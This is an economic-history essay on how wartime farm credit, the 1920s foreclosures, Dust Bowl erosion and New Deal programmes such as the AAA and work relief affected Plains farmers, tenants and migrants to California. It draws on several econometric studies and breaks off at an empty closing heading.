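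Their test compares counties across the country, using the number of banks in a county as a measure of how easily people there could borrow. In 1920, land was more expensive in counties with more banks. The raw figures imply that it cost 41 percent more in a county with many banks (the 75th percentile) than in one with few (the 25th), a difference they regard as an upper limit. Rising crop prices also raised land prices more where there were more banks.

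Because banks may choose to open where land is already valuable, Rajan and Ramcharan compared banks on either side of state borders, where soil and rainfall are much the same but the law made it hard to lend across the border. The association with local land prices was about four times as strong for banks within 40 miles in the same state as for banks equally near in the next state. Federal Reserve district lines, some of which divided states, gave a sharper result. Banks with a national charter could not lend on farmland outside their own district, but state-chartered banks could. Within the same state, national banks just across a district line had no detectable connection with land prices, while state-chartered banks across the line did. Differences in soil would be unlikely to explain that pattern, so credit itself very probably raised the price of land.

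The places with the most credit then had larger drops in land prices and more bank failures, and land prices there stayed unusually low for decades. The federal board that supervised a new system of land banks had seen the danger, and in 1919 it told its appraisers to value land by its historical earnings and ignore wartime prices. In some areas the board refused to let its banks lend more than $100 an acre on land that had just sold for over $400. But those banks held only about 3½ percent of farm mortgage debt at the end of 1920, so a farmer they turned down could usually borrow elsewhere.

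### Failing banks and called loans

Most banks on the Plains were small and local. In 1919 the twelve Plains and Mountain states covered by Jones and Durand (they treat Texas and Oklahoma separately) had 5,484 of them, with average deposits of $416,000. The banks lent much of this money to nearby farmers and ranchers, so when wheat was cheap or the rain failed, all of a bank's borrowers got into trouble at once.

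When farmers could not repay their loans, their banks soon had trouble paying depositors. To raise cash, the banks called in loans they would otherwise have extended, beginning with short-term ones for seed, livestock and machinery. Some farmers whose loans were called went out of business. Others took out a new mortgage on whatever share of their land was still free of debt to pay the bank. This refinancing largely explains the last part of the 236 percent increase in mortgage debt, which continued until 1923, three years after prices collapsed.

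The Federal Reserve raised its interest rate to 7 percent early in 1920 to stop speculation, and kept it there after crop prices collapsed. When lenders foreclosed, the forced sales drove land prices down further, which left neighbouring farmers with less collateral for their own loans. If their bank then closed, even farmers who had never missed a payment had to find a new lender. This was difficult because rural bankers decided whether to renew a loan based partly on what they knew of the borrower and the district.

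From 1921 to 1929, 5,411 banks suspended operations, 92 percent of them in places with fewer than 10,000 people. By the end of 1933, according to Jones and Durand, suspensions since 1921 equalled half the number of banks open in 1920, and 83 percent in South Dakota.

Messer and Rieder question whether bad mortgages alone could have closed so many banks. Loans on real estate of all kinds made up only 7.3 percent of commercial banks' assets in 1919. Using records of farm sales in 485 counties, they find that banks failed more often where lenders had taken more farms, but that deposit withdrawals predicted failure better. Farmers whose crops sold for too little to cover their bills drew on their savings, and those who gave up their farms withdrew what was left. The mortgage figure understates how much banks depended on farming, however. Rajan and Ramcharan report that banks' personal loans,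 some unsecured and others secured on livestock and other movable property, came to more than three times their loans on land. Whether banks failed because of withdrawals or bad loans, the trouble began with farmers' low incomes and left farmers short of credit.

### How many farms, and in which states

Economists usually measure the damage by distress transfers, which are farms lost through foreclosure, bankruptcy or surrender to the lender to avoid either. Many published "foreclosure rates" are actually rates of distress transfer. In Jones and Durand's history, the rate rose from 4 per 1,000 farms in 1920 to more than 18 in 1926, eased to 15.7 in 1929, and then reached 38.8 in the twelve months to March 1933. *Changing the Rules* (Wheelock 2008), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives the same peak and an average of more than 100,000 distress transfers a year from 1926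 to 1940. The rate fell after the peak as prices recovered, many states temporarily restricted foreclosures, and federal agencies refinanced farm loans.

From 1920 to 1940, distress transfers averaged about 17 per 1,000 farms a year, or roughly one for every three farms in the country over the whole period. Some farms probably went through more than one. If the sale of a farm brought less than the farmer owed, lenders in some states could claim the difference from his other property.

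Messer and Rieder find that farm distress did not begin to rise nationally until 1922, two years after prices collapsed. Loans made in 1919 were not yet due, some lenders were willing to wait, and many states gave borrowers a year or two to buy back their property.

The foreclosure rate also varied greatly by state. Alston (1983), in *Farm Foreclosures in the United States During the Interwar Period*, tested three explanations together and found support for each: low farm earnings in the 1920s and 1930s, overly optimistic expansion during the First World War, and differences in the structure of mortgage debt. More heavily indebted states had more foreclosures. Farms close to cities had fewer because they had steadier customers and paid less interest.

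A simpler comparison by Jones and Durand gives a similar result. Across the 48 states, the growth of mortgage debt between 1910 and 1920 had a correlation of 0.60 with later distress (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.46 for the rise in land values. They doubt that the difference means much. The link is even weaker among the ten Plains states.

| State | Growth of farm mortgage debt, 1910–20 (percent) | Distress transfers a year per 1,000 mortgaged farms, 1925–34 |
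|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | 272 | 88.8 |
| New Mexico | 556 | 88.3 |
| Montana | 906 | 67.9 |
| North Dakota | 192 | 62.3 |
| Colorado | 314 | 60.9 |
| Kansas | 111 | 58.4 |
| Nebraska | 215 | 58.1 |
| Oklahoma | 245 | 47.1 |
| Wyoming | 383 | 41.5 |
| Texas | 181 | 37.5 |

These rates are higher than the national ones above because they leave out farms with no mortgage. They also start in 1925, so they miss much of the earlier trouble in Montana.

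### Was the exodus driven by debt?

In Jones and Durand's history of the Plains, lenders took the most farms in the drier western part years before the exodus of the 1930s. Mortgage trouble appeared there, roughly where rainfall is below 20 inches a year, as early as the dry year of 1917. In Montana's sample counties, distress transfers doubled in the drought of 1919. The main wave followed the price collapse of 1920, and distress transfers peaked around 1924 or 1925. By the time of the great drought of the 1930s, lenders had taken most of the weaker farms, and the remaining farmers and their bankers had become more careful. This pattern does not fit the view that debt drove the exodus, because lenders should then have been taking the most farms where and when people were leaving.

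Many of the farms that failed had been too small from the start. Even after Congress enlarged the homestead in 1909, a settler could claim only 320 acres for crops, which was not enough to live on where harvests often failed. The average Montana farm grew from 517 acres in 1910 to 940 in 1930 as farmers combined holdings. Machinery encouraged this, but lenders had also taken many small owners' land.

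The mortgage trouble of the 1930s fell mostly on areas that had escaped it in the 1920s. These included the wetter eastern Plains, where distress peaked in the early 1930s, and the Dust Bowl country of western Kansas and eastern Colorado, which had held up "remarkably well" until then.

Western and central Kansas had dry, risky land like Montana's, but people had settled it around the turn of the century and had already learned what it could produce. Land prices stayed closer to what the land could earn. Insurance companies made few loans there, and the federal land bank was cautious. Jones and Durand plotted the land bank's foreclosures against wheat yields for every Kansas county and found that the counties that lost the most farms had average or better yields. The counties where farming was riskiest did slightly better than the rest. Farmers could evidently cope with a risky climate for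 years if they and their lenders had allowed for it when setting the size of the loan.

But people left these counties in the 1930s even though they had been cautious about debt and had come through the 1920s owing moderate amounts. Years of drought came on top of the lowest wheat prices in decades, a combination that would have left many of them without an income even if they had owed nothing. Jones and Durand call the departures a "mass exodus" but give no count, and Long and Siu's tracing of men through the census suggests that the term is too strong.

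Oklahoma and Texas, which supplied many of the migrants to California, also fit the debt explanation poorly. Both are near the bottom of the table. Western Texas, which includes part of the Dust Bowl, had one of the best mortgage records in the country. Eastern Oklahoma did worse, but Jones and Durand still rank the cotton district it belongs to as less troubled than the northern Plains and the other main trouble spots.

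A family that lost its farm did not necessarily leave the land. Statistics on distress transfers record the change of owner but not whether the family moved away, and these transfers peaked in the same years that the farm population grew by 2 million. A lender who took over a farm needed someone to work it if it was to earn anything, and the former owner was an obvious candidate. By the end of 1932, farms they had taken over and loans they were foreclosing on made up a quarter of the money that fifteen large life insurance companies had in farming.

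### Tenants and other people's debts

Most Oklahoma farmers were tenants and had no mortgage on the land they worked, but their landlords often did. Federal estimates of mortgage debt include farms run by tenants as well as by owners. A landlord who could not pay might lose the land to a bank or insurance company that had other plans for it. One who was just short of money might let the tenant's lease run out and farm the land himself.

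Rajan and Ramcharan cite a 1920s survey in which the large plantation owners of Arkansas got about 80 percent of their credit from local banks. Small tenants got most of theirs from those landowners and from merchants, who re-lent the banks' money at a higher price. So when a local bank called in its loans or closed, landowners had less to lend to their tenants.

The statistics on lost farms do not count tenants who had to move because their landlord could not pay. They record distress transfers of the owner's title, so one foreclosure on a plantation could force a dozen families to move and still appear as a single case. In the Southeast, the census also counted each sharecropper's plot as a separate farm, which makes the number of transfers per 1,000 farms look low. Jones and Durand correct for this by using mortgaged farms as the base, which gives a fairer picture of how owners and lenders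 fared but still leaves out the displaced tenants.

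## Who left the Plains, and how did they fare?

Unlike foreclosure records, census returns show where people went, but the two main studies based on these returns disagree about how many people the Dust Bowl drove out and whether it sent them to California. They agree more about what happened afterwards, as neither finds that people from the worst-hit places were earning much less on average by the end of the 1930s. The damage to the land was much greater, and some of the harm to people who had been children at the time appeared decades later.

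### Following men from one census to the next

Long and Siu started with men aged 16 to 60 who lived in the 20 worst-hit counties in 1930. Research assistants searched for them by hand in the 1940 census, matching name, race, state of birth and year of birth, and found 4,210. The assistants did the same for men who lived in those counties in 1920 and for a national sample in each decade. The samples leave out women, as well as sons and other male relatives living in someone else's household.

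| Percentage of men who changed county | 1920–30 | 1930–40 |
|---|---|---|
| From the 20 worst-hit counties | 47.2 | 51.6 |
| From the rest of the United States | 36.5 | 28.9 |

More than half of the region's men left their county in the 1930s, but nearly half had done so in the boom years of the 1920s. In 1930 only about one man in five lived in the state where he was born, compared with three in five nationally. Arrivals changed much more than departures, falling from about 47 percent of the starting population over the 1920s to 15.5 percent over the 1930s.

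The population of the 20 counties fell from 120,859 in 1930 to 97,606 in 1940. Long and Siu calculate that if people had left only at the 1920s rate, it would still have fallen, to 106,308. If newcomers had kept arriving at the 1920s rate, it would have grown to 136,079.

Of the men who changed county, half went less than 300 miles, and 63 percent were still in Colorado, Kansas, Oklahoma or Texas in 1940. Fewer than one in ten of the movers had gone to California, or about 5 percent of all the men in the sample. Movers from the same counties had been slightly more likely to choose California in the 1920s.

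Men who worked for wages off the farm were 12 percentage points more likely to leave their county than farmers of similar age, schooling and family circumstances, and hired farmhands were about 10 points more likely. Elsewhere in the country, occupation made little difference. Owning a home lowered the chance of leaving by 19 points, which fits the evidence from flat and hilly counties that owners could stay where tenants could not.

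Elsewhere in the country, men who were married, had small children or lived in the state where they were born tended to stay, but none of these ties had a measurable effect in the Dust Bowl counties. Long and Siu take this as a sign that many of the men who left had little choice.

### Comparing eroded counties with their neighbours

Some people who left the Plains in the 1930s might have left even without the Dust Bowl. To isolate the migration it caused, the economist Hornbeck's *Dust Bowl Migrants* (2023) compares 843 Plains counties, some of which had lost more than three-quarters of their topsoil and others less than a quarter. It compares counties in the same state that had similar farms, crops and populations before 1930, on the reasoning that falling prices, machines and the New Deal would have affected them in much the same way. The data come from the 1940 census, which recorded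 where people had lived in 1935, so the study did not have to match names between censuses and could include women. It covers 6.5 million people aged 25 to 55.

Over those five years, 7.2 percent of them moved more than 200 miles. The rate was 2.6 percentage points higher in badly eroded counties than in lightly eroded ones, while the rate of shorter moves hardly differed. Only 1.65 percent went to California, but erosion raised that figure too, by 0.69 percentage points in the worst counties. Hornbeck calculates that erosion sent an extra 63,000 migrants to California from moderately and badly eroded areas. That is at most about a fifth of the 300,000 to 400,000 people who, Gregory estimates, came there from four states over the decade. The dust probably sent more people to California than Hornbeck's figure shows, because it likely drove people out of lightly eroded counties as well.

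The people erosion pushed out seem to have had less schooling than the usual migrants. Men who moved away from the Plains had, on average, about one more year of schooling than men who stayed, but this advantage was half a year smaller for men from badly eroded counties than for men from lightly eroded ones. Hornbeck estimates that erosion caused about 30 percent of the long-distance moves from the worst counties. To lower the average by half a year, the men who made those moves must have had about 1.7 years less schooling than ordinary migrants, and so roughly half a year less than the men who stayed. This calculation assumes that erosion made some people leave without making anyone else stay. Migrants from eroded counties also travelled farther and scattered more widely, which suggests that they had planned less.

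### Why the studies disagree

Geography partly explains how men from the panhandle could be no more likely than other American movers to go to California, while erosion across the much larger Plains region pushed tens of thousands of people there. By 1940, other researchers had mapped the districts that sent the most migrants to California, and the 20 panhandle counties lay outside them.

The studies also use different baselines. Long and Siu compare departures with those of the 1920s and find them only somewhat higher. Hornbeck objects that the 1920s don't show what would have happened in the 1930s without the dust, because Americans elsewhere had started moving less. Long and Siu's own figures support him: between the two decades, the share of men changing county fell by 7.6 points in the rest of the country and rose by 4.4 points in the Dust Bowl counties. If the share would otherwise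 have fallen there as it did elsewhere, local conditions added about 12 points, which made the rate of departure very high for a depression even though it was close to normal for the region.

Hornbeck also suspects that some of the 4,210 matches are wrong. If a researcher links a Kansas man to a stranger of the same name and age in Ohio, the Kansas man appears to have moved even if he stayed home. Long and Siu reply that they care more about differences between places than about the level of migration, but false matches also shrink those differences. If one link in ten is wrong and every wrong link looks like a move, a true migration rate of 45 percent appears as 50.5 percent and a true rate of 20 percent as 28 percent, which shrinks the gap from 25 points to 22.5. Errors on that scale would make the differences Long and Siu found look smaller but would not overturn their results.

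Hornbeck's study begins in 1935, which is too late to capture many of the moves. Of the movers whom Long and Siu could also locate in 1935, 53 percent had already reached the county where they were living in 1940, so a study with that starting date counts those men as never having moved. Hornbeck regards 1935 to 1940 as the core of the Dust Bowl migration. This may be right for people who fled the dust itself, since the worst droughts came in 1934 and 1936, but many other people had already moved by then.

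Both studies find that people on farms were less likely to leave than others, and that only a minority of movers went to California. In Hornbeck's data, long-distance migrants were almost 10 percentage points less likely than those who stayed to have lived on a farm in 1935, and erosion narrowed that gap by an amount too small to distinguish from chance. Both studies also find fewer people arriving in the damaged counties, although Hornbeck's estimate is imprecise and smaller than the estimated rise in departures. A comparison between Plains counties would miss any fall in arrivals that affected all of them equally, so Long and Siu's explanation for the emptying of the panhandle still looks right.

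### Jobs and wages

The 1930 census did not record income, so Long and Siu estimated each man's income in 1930 and 1940 from the typical 1950 income for his occupation, then measured the change. By this measure, men who left the 20 counties did about 3 percent better than those who stayed. Among men who had been farmers in 1930, those who left did 9 to 11 percent better.

| Occupation in 1940 of men who farmed in 1930 | Left the 20 counties (percent) | Stayed (percent) |
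|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 39.4 | 72.4 |
| Labourer | 21.6 | 8.6 |
| Semi-skilled, such as carpenter, mechanic or salesman | 21.3 | 8.4 |
| High-skilled, such as manager, official or proprietor | 17.8 | 10.6 |

Outcomes varied widely around the average. Farmers who left were twice as likely as those who stayed to move up into skilled or semi-skilled work, but also two and a half times as likely to become labourers. Many still farmed elsewhere, and national evidence on moves from flat to hilly counties suggests that some of their new farms were poorer.

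The method rates every farmer as equally prosperous, and slightly less so than an unskilled labourer, so a ruined farmer who went to pick fruit counts as having gained. Long and Siu repeated the calculation without such men and got essentially the same result. They cannot rule out that migrants had several bad years between leaving home and the 1940 census.

Men who had been managers, officials or proprietors in 1930 are this sample's nearest equivalent to the professionals in the AI comparison, and those who left did worse than those who stayed. In 1940, 44 percent of the leavers still had high-skilled work and 39 percent had dropped to semi-skilled jobs, compared with 61 percent and 25 percent of the stayers. The groups are small, with 209 leavers and 256 stayers. Moving may not have caused the drop, because a shopkeeper whose business had failed was also more likely to leave.

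Hornbeck could use actual wages because the 1940 census asked people what they had earned in 1939. People who had lived in badly eroded counties in 1935 earned 1.3 percent less than people from similar but lightly eroded ones, wherever they lived in 1940. That gap is too small to distinguish from zero. For people from moderately eroded counties, the gap was 2.8 percent. After Hornbeck adjusted for schooling and age, those who had left and those who had stayed had similar losses. One would expect this if people kept leaving until wages at home were no worse than wages elsewhere.

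These figures understate the harm in two ways. They cover only people who worked at least 26 weeks in 1939, which leaves out anyone unemployed for most of the year. They also leave out farm profits, because the census recorded only wages and salaries. A farmer whose wheat blew away in 1935 and who was still on the same land in 1939 could have lost most of his income without affecting these figures.

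### What happened to the land

Owners of eroded land suffered large, lasting losses. *The Enduring Impact of the American Dust Bowl* (Hornbeck 2012) followed 779 Plains counties through most of the twentieth century. Between 1930 and 1940, the value of an acre of farmland fell by 30 percent in badly eroded counties and 17 percent in moderately eroded ones, relative to lightly eroded counties. The total loss by 1940 was $2.4 billion, or about $30 billion in 2007 dollars. The badly eroded counties had recovered almost none of their relative loss by the early 1990s.

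Farmers could have limited the damage by turning cropland into pasture or growing hay instead of wheat, since thin soil hurts grass less. Government soil experts urged these changes, but farmers mostly waited another 15 to 30 years to make them. In the long run, the changes recovered less than a quarter of the initial loss. Moscona (2025) adds that new farm technology also helped. Developers shifted their efforts to the crops the Dust Bowl had hit hardest, and land values fell less in counties that stood to benefit from this work.

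The badly eroded counties adjusted mainly by losing population. Factories did not move in to employ the people whom farming no longer needed. Relative to lightly eroded counties, their population had fallen 12 percent by 1940 and roughly a quarter by 1960. Their unemployment rate was only one percentage point higher than in lightly eroded counties in 1940, and the difference had disappeared by 1950. Retail trade declined more, with sales per person falling 12 percent relative to lightly eroded counties between 1930 and 1940.

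Because workers could leave, most of the measurable loss fell on landowners and on towns that depended on local customers. This is why land could lose almost a third of its value while wages barely changed. The modest wage effect is therefore a poor measure of how an owner who had put his savings into a farm fared.

### The children

Wage figures from 1939 don't cover people who were too young to work. In *The Dust Was Long in Settling*, Arthi (2017) used the censuses of 1980, 1990 and 2000 to study more than 4 million people born between 1900 and 1959 in 15 states on and around the Plains. She compared people who were in the womb or under 13 at some point in the 1930s with people born earlier or later, and tested whether the difference was greater in states with more erosion.

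Men exposed to the Dust Bowl as children were 0.8 percentage points more likely to be poor as adults and 1.1 points more likely to have a physical disability. Exposed women were 1.2 points less likely to have finished college, a large effect given that only about 15 percent of their generation did. Most of these harms were greatest for people exposed before birth or in their first few years. Arthi therefore suspects that poor nutrition and health in pregnancy and infancy mattered more than missed schooling.

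Children who lived through the Dust Bowl between the ages of 7 and 12 were more likely to finish high school, by about 3.5 percentage points for boys and 5 to 6 for girls. Children on the Plains had commonly worked on farms, and Arthi attributes the increase to farm failures, which left less work to keep them out of school.

These estimates are rougher than the ones for adults, because the later censuses recorded only a person's state of birth. A baby born in Houston is treated as having had the same exposure as one born in the Texas panhandle. Arthi found that the Depression, migration and early deaths probably could not explain the results. Government relief spending reduced some of the damage.

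### The Okies in California

These studies contain little about the cotton tenants who made up a large part of the migration to California. Long and Siu's counties grew little cotton, and Hornbeck leaves out Arkansas, Missouri, eastern Texas and south-eastern Oklahoma because they are not Plains country. Gregory is still the best source on these tenants, and describes a typical household as a small white family headed by young adults. About 95 percent of the migrants were white. Those who went to the cities usually found work and a decent standard of living fairly quickly. Families who looked for farm work in the valleys fared much worse. The photographer Dorothea Lange found people there living in tents, some with no money or food.

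Between 250,000 and 300,000 people had already made the same move from the region in the 1920s, about three-quarters as many as in the 1930s, according to figures that Long and Siu quote from a 1989 book by Gregory. The earlier migrants had been relatively well off and arrived in a growing economy.

Later migrants looked poor to Californians, and by local standards they were. In Hornbeck's data, men who came from the Plains between 1935 and 1940 earned about 29 percent less in 1939 than men already living in the same California counties, although they had about as much schooling. They were also more likely to have come from a farm. Californians compared the newcomers with themselves, whereas Long and Siu compare migrants with the people they left behind, so a family could be better off for having moved and still be the poorest in its new town.

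The Okies were also unpopular because they stayed after the harvest. Prologue Magazine, published by the US National Archives, explains that earlier farm workers in California, many of them Chinese, Japanese, Mexican or Filipino, had generally moved on once the crop was in. The Okies came as families with nowhere else to go, and they stayed through months without work, which further strained local services already stretched by the Depression.

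In February 1936 the Los Angeles police tried to keep poor migrants out of California. They sent 136 officers to 16 entry points on the borders with Arizona, Nevada and Oregon, with orders to turn back anyone with "no visible means of support". James Davis, the police chief who organised this "Bum Blockade", was himself a former cotton picker from Texas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD Blocked Dust Bowl Migrants at State Borders* (2003). Davis claimed to have turned away about 11,000 people by the end of March, but historians doubt that figure, according to Bunk's *Los Angeles' 1936 'Bum Blockade' Targeted American Migrants Fleeing Hardship*. The police withdrew after about two months, under threat of lawsuits.

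A 1933 California law also made it a crime to bring a poor person into the state. In 1939, district attorneys in several of the counties that had received the most migrants began to enforce it publicly. Gregory writes that courts convicted more than two dozen people for helping relatives move from Oklahoma and nearby states. Like many other states, California required years of residence before a newcomer could claim public assistance, so a migrant family might have no right to help either in California or in the state it had left.

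In 1940 the House of Representatives set up a select committee to "investigate the interstate migration of destitute citizens". The American Civil Liberties Union took the California prosecutions to the Supreme Court, which ruled in *Edwards v. California* (1941) that states had no right to stop poor people from moving in. Most of the decade's migrants had already arrived by then, and defence jobs were beginning to draw them away from farm work. Most families escaped poverty after the war, but as late as the 1970s, poverty experts in the San Joaquin Valley still found higher rates of poverty and welfare use among "Okies" than among other white residents.

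## Which New Deal programmes helped displaced people, and which displaced more?

The Agricultural Adjustment Administration (AAA) helped people who owned farmland, but in the cotton states it displaced many of those who worked that land for a share of the crop. From 1933, the government paid landlords to plant less, and some cleared tenants off their land as a result. Other landlords cleared tenants because they could not pay their own debts. Public works projects, which hired people at regular wages to build roads, dams and schools, raised workers' earnings the most. Work relief, which gave needy people short hours at low pay, probably saved lives but did little to revive private employment. The programmes meant specifically for displaced farm families were small, and economists know the least about them.

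### How an AAA contract worked

The AAA tried to raise farmers' incomes by shrinking their crops, and cotton looked like a good candidate. Whatley (1983), in *Labor for the Picking*, cites an estimate that between 1914 and 1929 a 1 percent fall in the price of cotton raised purchases by only 0.12 percent. With demand this insensitive to price, a smaller crop would raise the price by a larger percentage than it reduced sales, so farmers could earn more in total.

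A farmer who signed a contract agreed to stop growing cotton, wheat or another listed crop on some of his land. For each idle acre, he received a national rate multiplied by his land's average yield in earlier years. *The New Deal and the Diffusion of Tractors in the 1930s* (Fishback, Kantor and Sorensen, 2005) reports that committees of local producers helped decide the yield and acreage credited to him. Joining was voluntary, but heavy taxes on cotton grown beyond set limits made staying out costly. Contracts covered 73 percent of the usual cotton acreage in 1933 and 94 percent in 1935. They covered 75 percent of the usual wheat acreage.

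The money came from a tax on the firms that processed the crops, until the Supreme Court struck down the programme in January 1936. Less than seven weeks later, Congress passed a replacement that drew on general revenue and paid farmers for conserving soil. Whatley writes that in practice it was basically the same policy, made permanent.

### Why a landlord had reason to drop tenants

A hypothetical landlord has 100 acres of cotton and five sharecropping families, each working 20 acres for half the crop. The landlord signs a contract to idle 40 acres at $8 an acre, for a total of $320. The landlord could cut every family's plot to 12 acres and, if the payment is split like the crop, keep $160. The landlord could instead send two families away, idle their plots and keep the whole $320. The other three families would farm their 60 acres as before, and the landlord would have two fewer families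 to supply with mules and seed.

Whatley argues that the AAA made the right to land more valuable without securing tenants a share of the gain, and that it weakened cotton landlords' main reason for keeping tenants, which was the need for pickers in autumn. With less cotton to pick, and unemployed former tenants living nearby, a landlord could plough with a tractor in spring and hire pickers by the day at harvest. Observers in the 1920s had not expected this change until someone built a workable picking machine.

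The cotton contracts prohibited landlords from displacing tenants in this way, but they did not adequately protect tenants, who had little means of enforcing the ban. Holley's *The Negro in the New Deal Resettlement Program* points out that tenants had no place on the county committees that ran the programme. They also had little political influence. Most Black southerners could not vote, and Roosevelt took care not to offend southern congressmen.

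The economist Lee Alston doubts that landlords needed to evict anyone. Tenants had nowhere better to go during the Depression, so a landlord could tell them to sign over their part of the payment or accept a smaller share of the crop. In a study described by Fishback and colleagues, Alston and Joseph Ferrie looked at plantations in Jefferson County, Arkansas, where AAA payments per farm resident were above the state average. Between 1930 and 1937, wage hands there tended to move up to sharecropping and tenants moved down to it, while sharecroppers stayed sharecroppers. On this account, the programme made tenants poorer but did not necessarily move them off the land.

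### Evidence from the cotton states

Whatley estimated how many tenants landlords would have dropped if all of them had followed the financial incentive, and his figure was close to the actual decline, though the match may be partly coincidence. He acknowledges that some landlords probably kept their tenants and shared the payments, which would make his estimate too high. He suggests that unemployment made pickers cheaper to hire, which led other landlords to displace more tenants than he had allowed for, and that the two errors cancelled out.

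A broader study, *New Deal or No Deal in the Cotton South* (Depew, Fishback and Rhode, 2013), also found that the AAA played a significant role in displacing Black and white sharecroppers and Black managing tenants (share tenants who ran their own farms). According to *The Newest on the New Deal* (Fishback, 2018), a survey of research on the period, the numbers of Black and white sharecroppers fell by similar amounts in counties with more AAA cotton money, but the number of Black managing tenants fell more sharply than the number of white ones.

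Some of these people stayed on the same land as wage hands, pushing out people who had worked for wages before. Fishback (2016), in the review *How Successful Was the New Deal?*, reports that farm wages rose by about 9 percent when the AAA began, but this may only mean that more skilled people had become farmhands. A former tenant could earn more than the hand he replaced and still earn less than he had as a tenant. More babies of both races died in southern counties with more AAA spending. Malaria declined in the South, partly because people moved away from places where it was common.

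This evidence comes from the Cotton South, and Whatley concentrated on 23 counties in the Mississippi Delta, where large plantations held most of the land. The Plains wheat country had no comparable plantation system. A wheat farmer who signed a contract was often idling land he worked himself. He may have hired fewer hands at harvest, but he had no sharecropper families to remove.

Many of the migrants to California came from the cotton districts of Oklahoma and Texas, which resemble the Delta more closely. But most tenants in eastern Oklahoma were share tenants, and nearly all of the migrants were white. Depew and colleagues provide the weakest evidence of displacement for white share tenants. The AAA probably forced some "Okie" families off their farms, since Oklahoma tenants had so little security, but the research on the Deep South does not show that the programme was a main cause of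 the migration.

### Separating a programme from the distress that attracted it

Roosevelt's officials often sent more New Deal money to places in worse trouble. If economists simply compared counties that received a lot with counties that received little, a programme that helped could therefore look useless or even harmful.

According to Fishback, researchers compare each state or county with itself in other years to remove the effects of anything permanent about the place, such as its soil or its local laws. They also remove the effects of changes across the whole country in the same year, such as a new national tax. Neither step accounts for the possibility that officials may have sent extra money to a state because its economy had just got worse.

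To solve that problem, economists look for money that was distributed for reasons unrelated to local distress. Plenty was distributed for political reasons. Nearly every study finds that places whose voters had often switched between the parties in past presidential elections received more. Places whose congressmen sat on important committees also received more. If one of two otherwise similar counties received more relief because its voters switched parties more often, a later difference between the counties is more likely to be an effect of the relief. Economists call a voting record used in this way an instrument.

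The estimated effect of federal grants on state income depends heavily on the method used. Fishback and Valentina Kachanovskaya estimated how much a state's income rose for each extra dollar of grants between 1930 and 1940, known as the state income multiplier. A simple comparison gave $1.25 to $1.52. After they adjusted for permanent differences between states and for national changes, the estimate fell to between 26 and 45 cents. They then used only the spending predictable from each state's share of federal money in the 1920s, before anyone knew how badly the Depression would hit it. The estimate rose to between 67 and 96 cents, as expected if the government had been sending money to states in decline. When they also allowed each state its own long-term trend, the estimates became too imprecise to rule out no effect.

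No test can prove that an instrument is valid. Voters who switch parties might differ from other voters in some way that affects their incomes, though it is hard to see why this would matter after so many adjustments. A more practical problem is that the same political influence often brought in several programmes at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. As a check, researchers who study the farm programmes sometimes repeat their calculation for the 1920s, as if the money had arrived ten years early. An apparent effect before the programmes existed would show that something else was responsible.

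### Did the New Deal pay for the tractors?

Tractors spread during the 1930s despite the Depression, and AAA payments are an obvious possible cause because they gave landowners cash. Fishback and colleagues tested this by comparing the growth in tractor numbers from 1929 to 1939 in 3,018 counties with the federal money each had received. Their instruments for federal spending included congressional committee seats, past voting, and the presence of harbours and large rivers, where plans for public works were often ready.

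They found that farm loans increased the number of tractors more than AAA payments did. Each extra dollar of loans per farm resident increased the number of tractors by about 0.47 percent over the decade. An extra dollar of AAA money increased it by 0.12 percent, but this effect could not be distinguished from chance. When they also adjusted for farm size and tenancy, the effect of loans nearly doubled and the effect of AAA payments fell by two-thirds.

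The result for loans is uncertain because the instruments only weakly predicted where the loans went. They predicted AAA payments better, so the small AAA effect is more reliable. Fishback nevertheless concludes in later reviews that both the AAA and the loan programmes encouraged farmers to buy machinery.

Relief and public works spending also seems to have sped up tractor buying, by 0.19 percent for each dollar spent per resident. The projects kept workers in the area, so if officials released them at harvest time, farmers could mechanise ploughing and still hire people to pick the crop. But some farmers complained that relief jobs paid too well for anyone to leave them.

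Clarke (1991), in *New Deal Regulation and the Revolution in American Farm Productivity*, describes a similar pattern in the Corn Belt. Judging by the savings over horses, nearly twice as many farmers there should have bought tractors in the 1920s as did. During the Depression, tractor ownership rose from 25 to 40 percent. Clarke argues that financial constraints had held farmers back until New Deal agencies made borrowing cheaper and crop prices less risky. The Commodity Credit Corporation, for example, lent farmers money against a crop and let them hand over the crop instead of repaying if its price fell too low. Tractors also improved greatly in the 1930s, so some farmers would have bought them anyway.

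Cheap credit helped farmers who could borrow, but a loan that let one farmer buy a tractor could leave a neighbouring tenant without a farm.

### What relief and public works achieved

The government spent far more on relief and public works than on the AAA. About half of New Deal grants went to relief for the poor and unemployed, 18 percent to roads and large public works, and 11 percent to farmers through the AAA (Fishback 2014, *The Impact of New Deal Spending and Lending During the Great Depression*). Most of the rest went to veterans.

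Government work relief took people who could show that they were poor, limited their hours and paid them between half and two-thirds of the hourly wage on public works. It briefly provided up to 4 million jobs in the winter of 1933–34, and after that its main programmes employed between 1.5 and 3.3 million people at a time. Public works projects did not have to hire from the relief rolls and employed far fewer people, about 1 million at their peak in June 1934 and around 300,000 by the end of the decade.

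An extra dollar of relief and public works spending raised a state's income by 88 cents to $1.10. An extra dollar of AAA money raised it by at most 15 cents, and in some estimates income fell. The AAA paid farmers to produce less, and losses among other rural people largely offset landowners' gains. These figures do not show the spending's effect on the whole country, because some of the money flowed to other states and taxpayers in other states may have covered part of the cost.

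Relief and public works spending also drew people in, accounting for about 15 to 20 percent of the increase in migration into the counties that received it. This helped people who had lost a farm elsewhere, but existing residents worked shorter weeks and found it harder to get relief when they lost their jobs. Many local authorities restricted relief for newcomers. Counties that received more AAA money, by contrast, lost slightly more people than they gained.

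The clearest benefit of relief was to health. In a study of 114 cities, every additional $2 million of relief (in 2000 dollars) was associated with one fewer infant death, one fewer suicide, 2.4 fewer deaths from infectious disease and one fewer from diarrhoea. Fishback considers these reductions in deaths alone enough to justify the cost. A 10 percent increase in work relief also reduced property crime by about 1.5 percent, whereas a 10 percent increase in private employment reduced it by about 10 percent. These results are for cities, though, and do not show how much relief helped a family on a dry farm in Kansas.

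Work relief did little to create private jobs. *The Dynamics of Relief Spending and the Private Urban Labor Market* (Neumann, Fishback and Kantor, 2007) found that before 1935, eight extra relief jobs in a city went with about one extra private job. After 1935, each extra relief job went with the loss of two-thirds of a private one. The paper also found that private earnings rose after relief spending increased. Employers may have had to pay more to attract workers, and so hired fewer. Many people thought relief work was more secure than a private job that might end within a month, and they did not trust officials who promised to take them back onto relief. Some stayed on work relief for years.

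### Who was better off by 1940?

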